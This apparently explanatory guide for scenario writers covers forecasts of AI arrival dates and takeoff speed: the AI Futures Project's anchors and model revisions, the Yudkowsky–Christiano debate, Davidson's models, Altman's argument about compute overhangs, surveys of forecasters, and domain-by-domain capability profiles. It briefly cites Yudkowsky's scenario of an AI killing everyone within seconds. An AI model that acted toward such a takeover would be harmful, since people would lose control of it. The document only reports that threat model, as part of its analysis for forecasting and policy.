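The doubling time comes mainly from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, about seven months apart, which gave uplifts of 1.25 and then 4. The gain (the uplift minus one) rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The second survey was about Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both sensed slower growth.

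He argues that staff who exaggerate AI's help would distort the doubling time only if their exaggeration grew over time. That is reasonable, but the two surveys also differed in method. The first figure was a median among staff chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean. Two points collected in different ways are weak evidence for a growth rate, and the first two rows of the table show that the choice of rate moves the arrival date by six months.

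Kokotajlo's published median in August was November 2027, also six months earlier than the date the simple calculation gives with his inputs. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over the last coding tasks and speeds up research, which probably explains some of the difference.

### Why agreement between the anchors proves little

All three anchors gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck by this, because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence for the dates, because if the revenue anchor had given 2045 and the uplift anchor 2028, at least one of them would have had to be badly wrong.

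But the anchors are not independent. The same few people chose the inputs for all of them, and they concede that they may have leaned unconsciously towards dates they already believed. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland saw those of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift inputs. The revenue anchor uses the ECI to convert capability into income, and the uplift anchor uses it to correct for Mythos Preview. All three results then go through the same projections of chips, staff and research. If those projections are too slow, all three dates will be too late, even if they agree.

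Something like this seems to have happened within three months. In November 2026, METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI was already speeding up progress by more than was at all likely under the model, and the agreement in August had not indicated that this was coming.

### The first model and its critics

Lifland and Jurkovic had used a second method in April 2025. They took RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that can score both people and AI systems, and fitted an S-shaped curve to project that AI would come near the maximum score in 2026. They then added the months AI would need to master what the benchmark left out, such as large codebases, vague instructions and several projects at once. The median arrival dates from the two methods were 2027 or 2028. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the second method with their own estimates and got 2032.

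Inference Magazine's reviewer of *AI 2027* accepted that superhuman coders were coming but called March 2027 aggressive, and thought they could arrive in any year from 2027 to 2035. The reviewer objected to the S-curve because the evidence for it came from older multiple-choice tests. AI had improved on those tests as models grew larger and held more knowledge, while the newer gains in coding came from training on narrow tasks and might not follow the same path. The reviewer also pointed out how much uncertainty is hidden by giving events specific dates. For just one of the gaps, making the coder fast and cheap enough, Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to four years.

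The reviewer did not share the assumption that doublings would keep getting faster. Doublings had sped up in 2024, but companies had only just begun training AI for long tasks, and a single change of method can raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. By December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned towards much the same explanation and expected growth to slow again. The fast trend had continued as of April 2026, which supports a shorter doubling time but doesn't settle whether the doubling time will keep shrinking.

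The authors accepted other criticisms and revised both methods in May 2025, which moved Lifland's results two years later, from 2027 to 2029 and from 2028 to 2030. They later found a mistake in the code that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. If AI multiplied the pace of research by 1.1 today and by 8.5 at arrival, the multiplier halfway there should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The error had brought the model's median forward by about nine months. The reviewer had disagreed most strongly about how much a superhuman coder would speed up research. *AI 2027* assumed a factor of five, but the reviewer expected between 1.2 and three, because AI companies are short of chips for experiments rather than programmers. The December 2025 model was the first to include that limit.

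### Later, then earlier again

Kokotajlo's medians show how often an arrival date taken from a forecast can become outdated. The milestones in this table differ somewhat in difficulty, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | First model |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Rebuilt model |
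| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Faster progress on METR's tasks |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | New anchors |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The shift in December 2025 came mostly from changes to the model rather than from slower AI progress than expected. With Lifland's inputs, the old model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings sped up and in September 2028 if they didn't. The new one put it in December 2031, between three and five years later. In the project's breakdown of the five-year shift, about two years came from expecting less help from AI before the milestone, partly because the old model had ignored the rising difficulty of finding improvements. Slower growth in chips and staff added a year, and so did the need for chips to run experiments. Revised inputs, mostly about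 the time horizon, added the last year, and only about seven months of that reflected slower progress than expected. A writer who moved a scenario from 2027 to 2031 because of the new model would therefore have been responding mainly to improvements in the modeling.

In April 2026, new evidence accounted for more of the change. *Q1 2026 timelines update* reports that Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid 2030, about as far as Kokotajlo's did. METR had released a new version of its measure and tested several new models, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months each.

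The November 2026 update instead forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. An AI must qualify as an Automated Coder to count as one, so the Automated Coder milestone can't come later. Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid 2028. They also kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, as they thought METR's report implied. This moved the median arrival date earlier, to February 2027. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, made the median later because the rise to 1.7 was then less steep. They found no firm explanation for why their model's forecast had been so far off. With an unexplained error of this size, the model is a weak guide to the exact month, even if the direction of the change is right.

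Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but came to think that people were revising their forecasts too quickly (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). Tadepalli objects that much of Anthropic's acceleration may come from more computing power for experiments. If so, AI's own contribution is below 1.7, and Lifland and colleagues kept the wrong simulations. Tadepalli also doubts that skill at AI research will carry over quickly to other fields, but this concerns what follows the milestone, not when it arrives.

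These revisions are small compared with the earlier ones. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces both authors' median dates for AGI, which the project equates with TED-AI. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and had moved to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2031 in April 2025.

### The year in the title

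In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder arrives at least a year earlier than the median forecasts of the people who worked on the scenario's dates. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Jurkovic both had medians of 2028 for that milestone, Lifland had 2030, and the FutureSearch forecasters had 2033. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by a member of the team, suggested treating the scenario as the 80th percentile for speed, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

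The title year was the team's most likely single year, which can fall well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, the first year by which the chances add up to at least half. The same forecast could therefore produce a scenario called "2027" or one called "2030".

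Newspapers confused two kinds of forecast when the rebuilt model appeared. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared the old most likely year with the date the new model gives when every input is at its median, which can differ from the median of all the simulations. The newspapers had also taken the website's default date for Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's inputs. Such comparisons include the difference between two kinds of forecast, or between two forecasters, as well as any real change of mind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had in fact moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The project admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first.

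A scenario writer can avoid the same confusion with a short note beside the date. If "November 2027" is labeled "Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, as of August 2026, if nobody deliberately slows development", readers can see whose forecast it is and when to look for a newer one.

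## Separating the arrival date from the speed of takeoff

A label such as "Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder" gives the date when AI reaches one milestone, but not how long it takes to reach the next. The table shows the four combinations of two invented arrival dates and two takeoff lengths (nine months, as in *AI 2027*, and five years).

| Automated Coder arrives | Superintelligence after a nine-month takeoff | Superintelligence after a five-year takeoff |
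|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | October 2028 | January 2033 |
| January 2036 | October 2036 | January 2041 |

If an Automated Coder arrives early and takeoff is slow, superintelligence comes in 2033, almost four years sooner than with a late arrival and a fast takeoff. But people have five years to get used to the Automated Coder before superintelligence comes, compared with nine months in the late, fast case.

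In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates the arrival date from the speed of takeoff when listing what people who expect superintelligence soon tend to believe. They think AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that the resulting systems will quickly far exceed the best humans, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. A sceptic can accept the claim about automation but reject the one about speed.

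Subtracting one median arrival date from another can give a badly misleading estimate of a takeoff's length. On AXRP, Lifland explained that his median dates for the Automated Coder and for TED-AI (AI that matches top experts at nearly everything) were three years apart, although his median for the gap itself was only about 1.25 years. Suppose there are three equally likely futures, in which the Automated Coder arrives in 2028, 2030 or 2040, and TED-AI follows ten years, one year and one year later, respectively, in 2038, 2031 or 2041. The median dates are 2030 and 2038, eight years apart, but the median gap is one year. A writer who wants the length of a typical takeoff should ask forecasters for it directly.

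### OpenAI's preferred combination

OpenAI's chief executive set out the same four combinations in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023). He wrote that many at the company thought early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest.

A slow takeoff leaves more time to learn from real systems how to make them safe, and more time for society to adapt. Altman's argument for also preferring an early arrival was that it makes a slow takeoff more likely. Anyone who could choose the arrival date and the takeoff speed independently would surely choose a late arrival with a slow takeoff, which gives just as much time during the takeoff and more before it.

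He gave two reasons. The first was that companies would find it easier to coordinate, presumably because few of them were then at the frontier. The second was that there would be less of a compute overhang, meaning a stock of chips that a new AI could exploit at once. If researchers stopped work for ten years while chipmakers carried on, the first AGI built after they resumed might run on a small cluster. Its owner could then immediately run huge numbers of copies or train something much larger. If AGI instead arrives while it still needs most of the world's suitable chips, scaling up further has to wait for factories to make more.

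The first objection is that an earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* notes that the forecast for superintelligence on Metaculus, a forecasting site, had moved from 2043 to 2031, which cut the time left from twenty years to eight. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thought the change was probably an overreaction, but he complained that OpenAI had helped to "burn timeline". He argued that if the company really wanted society to adapt gradually, it would release one AI, wait until people had adjusted, and then release the next.

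Alexander also tried to reconstruct a better argument for speed than the one in the statement. A careful company with a two-year lead might be wise to save that lead until dangerous AI was close, when two extra years of safety research would be more useful. Rapid research now would also use up the easy improvements in algorithms, so that a future AI couldn't find them all at once. And a frightening but survivable accident might come years, rather than months, before the real danger.

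He still rejected the trade. He doubted that a lead would last, because Google, Facebook and Anthropic had matched OpenAI's language models within months. Safety researchers told him they already had more than enough to study. And the plan would work only if companies and governments behaved well later, when commercial pressure was greatest.

Others disputed the claim about chips. A LessWrong reader of *Planning for AGI and beyond* pointed out that companies in 2023 could still greatly increase their spending on compute, so a very early AGI would arrive with plenty of room to expand. Another asked why someone worried about an overhang would raise money to manufacture more AI chips, as Altman later did. The first objection matters more to scenario writers because it shows that a late arrival can have different causes. Unused chips may pile up if AGI is late because research stopped, but there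 may be none if it is late because the problem is hard and companies spend all they can throughout. Scenario writers therefore need to explain why AGI is late before they can say much about the takeoff.

OpenAI's later position puts less weight on starting early. In *AI progress and recommendations*, the company asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches AI that can improve itself. Slowing down then would directly lengthen the takeoff.

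### The argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Researchers had been arguing about takeoff speed for years before Altman's statement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of AI, made the case for a fast takeoff in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An AI that can improve its own design also gets better at making further improvements, so it might go from modest to overwhelming ability with little warning. Yudkowsky has since described a scenario in which the world economy is still growing at 5% a year when an AI kills everyone within seconds.

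In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Paul Christiano argued that the disagreement about takeoff speed is about what happens before powerful AGI arrives. He expected plenty of warning, because he thought weaker systems would already have transformed the world by then. He proposed calling takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a single year.

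People define "slow" and "fast" takeoff differently. AI Impacts lists Christiano's test alongside the definitions in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The nine-month takeoff in *AI 2027* is moderate by Bostrom's definition but probably fast by Christiano's, since the economy has no time to double beforehand. Scenario writers can avoid the confusion by stating the number of months between two named milestones.

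History offers some support for Christiano's pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC. But none of the past accelerations involved a technology that could do research on itself, so the record is weak evidence about whether AI would break the pattern.

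Christiano's test measures diffusion as well as capability. If a company kept a superintelligence inside its own data centres for two years, economic output might barely change despite an enormous jump in capability. Output could also double because firms slowly put a modest AI to use. The test is therefore a poor definition of takeoff speed for a writer who treats capability and diffusion separately, as the British office does, but it is a useful check on how much warning the public would get.

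By November 2026, Christiano thought there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, because the world economy has not come close to doubling in four years.

### From argument to models

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes a model in which capability rises continuously with training compute and better algorithms. Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much additional effective compute AI would need to go from doing the first 20% of them to doing all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, so the remaining increase in effective compute takes less time.

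Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives an estimate of about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The post compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, which is continuous but terrifyingly steep. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI came to regard AGI as a continuous process rather than a single breakthrough, but the same comparison applies, because a continuous process can still finish within a year.

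Davidson's three years can't be compared directly with the nine months of *AI 2027*, because the starting points differ. AI that can do a fifth of all jobs may come well before AI that can do all of a leading company's coding. His forecasts also show that the arrival date can need revising separately, based on its own evidence. His original inputs gave a median AGI date of 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and when the AI Futures Project put in the newer data, the median moved to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

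In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden later asked the narrower question of how far AI could improve itself if nobody added chips. In a software intelligence explosion, each round of improvement takes less time than the last. To estimate whether this would happen, they relied mainly on past trends in algorithmic efficiency, such as how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance.

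The important quantity, usually called r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. If r is above 1, improvements come quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, and growth slows unless something else, such as a new chip plant, boosts it.

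### How the length of each doubling sets the pace

The same idea is easier to use in a scenario when it is written in months. Suppose the factor by which AI speeds up AI research doubles in T months, and each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is then

T + bT + b²T + … + bⁿ⁻¹T = T(1 − bⁿ) ÷ (1 − b)

This works for any b except 1. If b is exactly 1, every doubling takes T months and the total is nT.

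Six doublings make research 64 times as fast. In this example, the first doubling takes six months, and each later one takes b times as long as the one before. When b is 0.7, the doublings take 6, 4.2, 2.9, 2.1, 1.4 and 1.0 months, about 18 in total. When b is 1.2, they take 6, 7.2, 8.6, 10.4, 12.4 and 14.9 months, about 60 in total. The table adds two more values of b and the results after ten doublings.

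| b | Six doublings | Ten doublings | Upper limit, however many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 18 months | 19 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 36 months | 60 months | None |
| 1.2 | 60 months | 156 months | None |

The last four doublings add less than two months at b = 0.7 and eight years at b = 1.2. When b is below 1, the total time can never exceed T ÷ (1 − b), so research in the second row would become infinitely fast after 20 months. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but perhaps not before AI was far beyond human researchers.

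The speed of takeoff also depends on T, the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes a year instead of six months, every figure in the table doubles. Six doublings at b = 0.7 then take 35 months, about as long as six doublings at b = 1 when the first takes six months. A scenario with self-improving AI therefore specifies the speed of takeoff only if its writer chooses both T and b.

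### Compute limits and research taste

Automating a company's coding has a limited effect on the speed of takeoff, because finished code still has to wait for chips to run the experiments. On AXRP, Lifland said that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold in the AI Futures Model.

Research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, helps with this shortage. If an AI's taste is five times better, the company gets five times as much from each hour of chip time. Taste has limits too, but the AI Futures Project thinks they are further away. It therefore expects that a very fast takeoff would come mostly from taste, and it calculates b for an imaginary case in which only taste improves after AI takes over all AI research.

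The calculation uses two numbers. The first, β (beta), is the number of times a company must double its accumulated research to double its software efficiency. The second, m, is the number of times research taste doubles when software efficiency doubles. To double taste, the company must therefore double its accumulated research β ÷ m times. Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m) times as much research as the previous one, but the company now does research twice as fast, so

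b = 2^(β/m) ÷ 2

With Lifland's median inputs in December 2025, β was 0.315 and m was 0.248. Each doubling of taste then needed about 2.4 times as much research as the last, so a company working twice as fast would still take 1.2 times as long to complete it. The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* used a b of about 0.7. The project attributes most of the difference to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves.

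In the median case, taste alone doesn't produce a self-sustaining acceleration. But the uncertainty is wide, with successive doublings getting faster (b below 1) in 38% of the simulations and b below 0.7 in 17%. Nobody had published direct measurements of how AI's research taste improves, so the project asked people how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than the median ones. It then estimated how quickly AI would cross that range, based on how quickly AI had crossed the human range in other fields.

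Takeoff can still be fast when b is above 1. In the full model, companies keep adding chips and better coding still helps a little, so takeoffs are faster than in the calculation for taste alone. With Lifland's inputs, 26% of simulations went from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. He gave faster takeoffs a higher chance in his own forecast, mainly because the model omits AI's help with designing chips, building factories and expanding the wider economy.

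In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made two changes to the takeoff part of the model, with opposite effects on takeoff speed. It began to simulate the leading company's training runs. A new algorithm doesn't improve an AI that is already trained, so the company must spend time training another one before it benefits. This made takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones rarer. Lifland also raised two estimates about research taste after seeing results from a forthcoming test by P-Zero Research. He now considered the best researchers' taste 4 times as valuable as the median researcher's, up from 3.7, and raised his figure for how quickly AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3. Kokotajlo kept his figure for that rate at 3. The 38% and 17% date from before these changes.

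Brendan Halstead adjusted the new results by hand to limit both very long and very short takeoffs. To allow for AI-designed chips and factories, he gave each simulation an equal chance of having a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum, in case research has steps that no amount of intelligence can skip. He used round numbers, which reflect how little anyone knows about either limit. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on arrival dates, and that arguments about how to model takeoff mattered more than any evidence he expected in the following year.

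### Does an early arrival mean a fast takeoff?

In the AI Futures Model, a very fast takeoff is more likely when the superhuman coder arrives early. Among simulations in which it arrived in 2027, 35% had a b below the old *AI 2027* value, about twice the share among all simulations. Most early arrivals therefore still lacked a very fast takeoff.

Part of the link arises because AI that greatly speeds up research both brings the coding milestone forward and shortens the steps that follow. Another part comes from the modellers' assumption that AI's research taste tends to improve quickly in simulations where its coding does. That is plausible, since the same training might improve both, but the simulations can't provide evidence for a correlation that the modellers built into them.

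Kokotajlo wasn't sure about the correlation, even though it came from his own team's model. He suspected that a late arrival might bring an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would have vast amounts of compute by then. He also thought the first methods to reach the milestone might be wasteful, so the new AI could easily find many ways to use compute more efficiently. This is close to Altman's argument about the overhang, though Kokotajlo used it only to question the correlation and not, as Altman did, to recommend an early arrival.

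The disagreement depends on what happens to compute before the AI coder arrives. Lifland expects growth in chips and research staff to slow a lot in the 2030s. A coder that arrives in 2036 would then have a larger stock of chips than one that arrives earlier, but the stock would grow by less each year. The larger stock favours a fast start because many copies of the AI could work in the first month. The yearly increase matters more if the takeoff lasts for years. Nobody has yet shown which effect would be stronger, so scenario writers have no good reason to rule out any of the four combinations of early or late arrival and fast or slow takeoff.

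### What forecasters say when asked separately

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to separate the arrival date from the speed of takeoff in a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events of all kinds. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean progress at least three times as fast. The median estimate was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters.

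Those answers combine arrival with takeoff, since a forecaster could give a low figure because capable AI would come too late or because it wouldn't speed up research enough. The same people were therefore asked to assume that by 2027 AI already outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The specialists' median changed little, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Much of the original gap between the groups apparently came from disagreement about when AI would become that capable. Even under that assumption, both groups thought a threefold acceleration unlikely.

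The answer depended on the milestone. Both groups thought that beating people on RE-Bench's day-long research tasks would reveal little, since many expected AI to do so by 2027 anyway. But the specialists thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. The forecasters apparently thought AI could excel at research projects without a fast takeoff, but found it harder to imagine AI making researchers unnecessary without one.

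The deadline also makes the question stricter than it looks. The last two-year period that fits is 2027 and 2028. If progress continued at its old pace throughout 2027, it would have to be five times as fast in 2028 to produce six years' worth of progress in two. A takeoff that began in late 2028 would not count however fast it was, so the low probabilities partly reflect the short time allowed.

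METR called the results suggestive, and eighteen people are too few to settle much. Forecasters may also misjudge the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a larger survey from the end of 2025, in which the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard coding benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This is evidence that experts put arrival dates too late, but not that they underestimate how fast AI improves after that.

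A forecaster can see some chance of a sudden acceleration within a few years and still have a much later median date for full automation. In a November 2026 discussion with Kokotajlo, published by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance of a software-only acceleration in the next three years. He defined this as AI improving itself on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data for long enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. His median date for full automation was still 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of such an acceleration above 50%.

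A writer who used only Erdil's median would produce a calm scenario ending in 2040 and omit the possibility of drastic change before 2030, which he puts at up to 20%. Using only that 20% might place him among the people who expect superintelligence soon. His two answers also seem linked, because he sees a fast takeoff as the main route to very early superintelligence. Without one, he thinks AI still needs many years of more chips and data.

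His views have changed on both questions. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a podcast episode from April 2025, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later and thought an intelligence explosion implausible. Nineteen months later, Erdil's median date for AGI was at least five years earlier, and he gave an intelligence explosion a meaningful chance.

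### What a single diagonal leaves out

The simplest scenario set has one scenario in which AI arrives late and improves gradually, and another in which it arrives early and improves rapidly. This set leaves out late arrival with rapid improvement and early arrival with gradual improvement. Without those combinations, it can be hard to tell whether a policy fails because of the arrival date or the speed of takeoff.

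Suppose a ministry has two plans in January 2027. It wants to train a corps of AI inspectors, which takes three years, by the time the Automated Coder arrives. It also hopes for an international treaty before superintelligence. It expects governments to start negotiating seriously only after they have seen an Automated Coder, and then to need eighteen months. The dates from the start of this section give the following results for the two plans.

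| Scenario | Inspectors ready in time? | Treaty agreed in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival, fast takeoff | No | No |
| Early arrival, slow takeoff | No | Yes |
| Late arrival, fast takeoff | Yes | No |
| Late arrival, slow takeoff | Yes | Yes |

If the set has only the first and last scenarios, both plans succeed or fail together. Officials might conclude that the plans do the same job and cancel one to save money. The middle two rows show that the success of the inspector plan depends on the arrival date, while that of the treaty depends on the speed of takeoff. The ministry could then start training inspectors sooner in case of an early arrival, and draft most of the treaty in advance in case of a fast takeoff.

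The missing scenarios also change how officials would interpret the news. If every early arrival in their set leads to superintelligence within months, they may declare an emergency as soon as a company announces an Automated Coder. If the takeoff then lasts five years, they will have used up money and public patience long before the most dangerous systems exist. In the 2030s, they could make the opposite mistake. If their set pairs late arrival only with slow takeoff, they may take a decade of steady progress as a sign that the next step will be gradual too. But if Kokotajlo's suspicion is right, companies will have spent that decade building the data centres that make a sudden takeoff possible.

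## One overall capability level or uneven progress by domain

An arrival date and a takeoff speed both describe AI as if it had a single level of capability. Real systems have uneven, or "jagged", capabilities. An AI may outdo professional programmers and still be unable to run a kitchen. A scenario writer can move AI along one scale or give each domain, such as coding, biology or robotics, its own level. This set of levels is called a capability profile.

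### The case for one scale

AI models that do well on one benchmark (a standard test for AI) tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that they rank the models identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

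If one result predicts many others, a single number can stand in for most of them. Epoch AI calculates one from 41 benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Most models have taken only some of the tests, so Epoch borrows a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, their scores on B link the other two tests. The method estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, along with a slope a for how sharply scores rise with capability:

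expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch fixed the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, on its medium setting, 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be expected to score 12%, GPT-5 50%, and a model with 170 points 88%. A scenario writer who picks an ECI for 2030 can therefore work out a likely score on every benchmark in the index.

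The AI Futures Project connects the index to the inputs of AI development. Its model treats ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute:

ECI = p + q × log₁₀(effective compute)

Every tenfold increase in effective compute adds q points. The project chooses p and q to match the index's current level and growth, which it estimated in August 2026 at 161 points and 15 points a year. If effective compute were growing tenfold a year, q would be 15. If faster research then raised that growth to a hundredfold a year, the index would rise by 30 points a year.

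A single scale can still allow different abilities to be at different levels. In the project's model, coding and research taste each improve along their own curve as effective compute grows, so one can be far ahead of the other. But within any one simulation, a given amount of effective compute always corresponds to the same levels of coding and taste. The project itself calls the idea that a single quantity of training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught".

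### What a high correlation leaves out

The correlations partly reflect the passage of time. Some of Epoch's benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test. The rankings might agree much less among models released within a few months of each other.

Rankings also don't show how far apart systems are. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every three months in contest mathematics and every 20 months in Tesla's self-driving software. Over five years, those rates would make the mathematics tasks about a million times longer and the drives eight times longer. If each new system beat the last in both domains, the two rankings would still have a correlation of 1. Epoch's evidence is a good reason to expect AI in 2030 to be better at most things than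 AI in 2026, but a poor guide to how much better it will be at each.

Even on a single scale, equal steps may not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not increase ability as much as going from 115 to 130. METR's time horizon has a similar problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

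### The OECD's nine indicators

Hobbs and colleagues give the most systematic profiles in a published scenario set. They use nine indicators that the OECD developed with AI researchers and psychologists. Each indicator has five levels, and level 5 is roughly human performance. The table gives the scores for their four main scenarios and for two variants of Progress Continues. Metacognition means judging one's own reasoning, including knowing what one doesn't know.

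| Indicator | Late 2024, and Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates | Forgetful AI | Digital-Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
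| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The four main scenarios score AI in nine domains but come close to using a single scale. Hobbs and colleagues assume that the domains keep improving at roughly their current relative rates, so no score falls from one scenario to the next. They relax this assumption in the variants. In Forgetful AI, developers make breakthroughs in creativity and vision but can't get AI to retain what it learns on the job. In Digital-Only AI, robots and the interpretation of real-world scenes lag behind.

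The scores for Digital-Only AI and Forgetful AI both add up to 30, so a reader who saw only the average would think the two variants equally advanced. Suppose a ministry wants to move redundant office workers into warehouse jobs. That could work in Digital-Only AI, where software can complete a month-long office project but robots have hardly improved since 2024. In Forgetful AI, robots are better and an office worker who remembers last year's dispute with a supplier still has an advantage, so the ministry might do better to leave some of those workers where they are.

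### Domains bundled into one description

The Government Office for Science describes progress by domain in each of three trajectories. In the slowest, AI outperforms experts at software and completes tasks that would take them days, but skilled people remain better at negotiation and strategy. Robots do repetitive work in factories. In the middle trajectory, AI does software tasks that take a month or longer, sustains working relationships by email and guides robots through some tasks in ordinary surroundings. In the fastest, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive work, and robots can handle complex tasks in many industries.

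Coding, social skill and robotics all improve together from one trajectory to the next. This keeps the scenarios short but leaves out a world with the software of the fastest trajectory and the robots of the slowest. The office does say that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios. It also expects AI to reach roughly human level in some strategically important domains before others, and for that reason advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI.

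Bundling also makes a description less likely to come true in full. Suppose a scenario describes coding, social skill and robotics, and each has a 50% chance of reaching the level described. The whole description has a 50% chance of being right if the three always rise together, but a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) if they are independent.

Forecasters can avoid this by asking which description comes closest, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its three scenarios, each of which covers several kinds of work. But the answer then depends on how much weight each person gives each domain. Two economists who make the same predictions about AI coding and robotics in 2030 could choose different scenarios because one considers factory work more important.

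### Why AI may stay uneven

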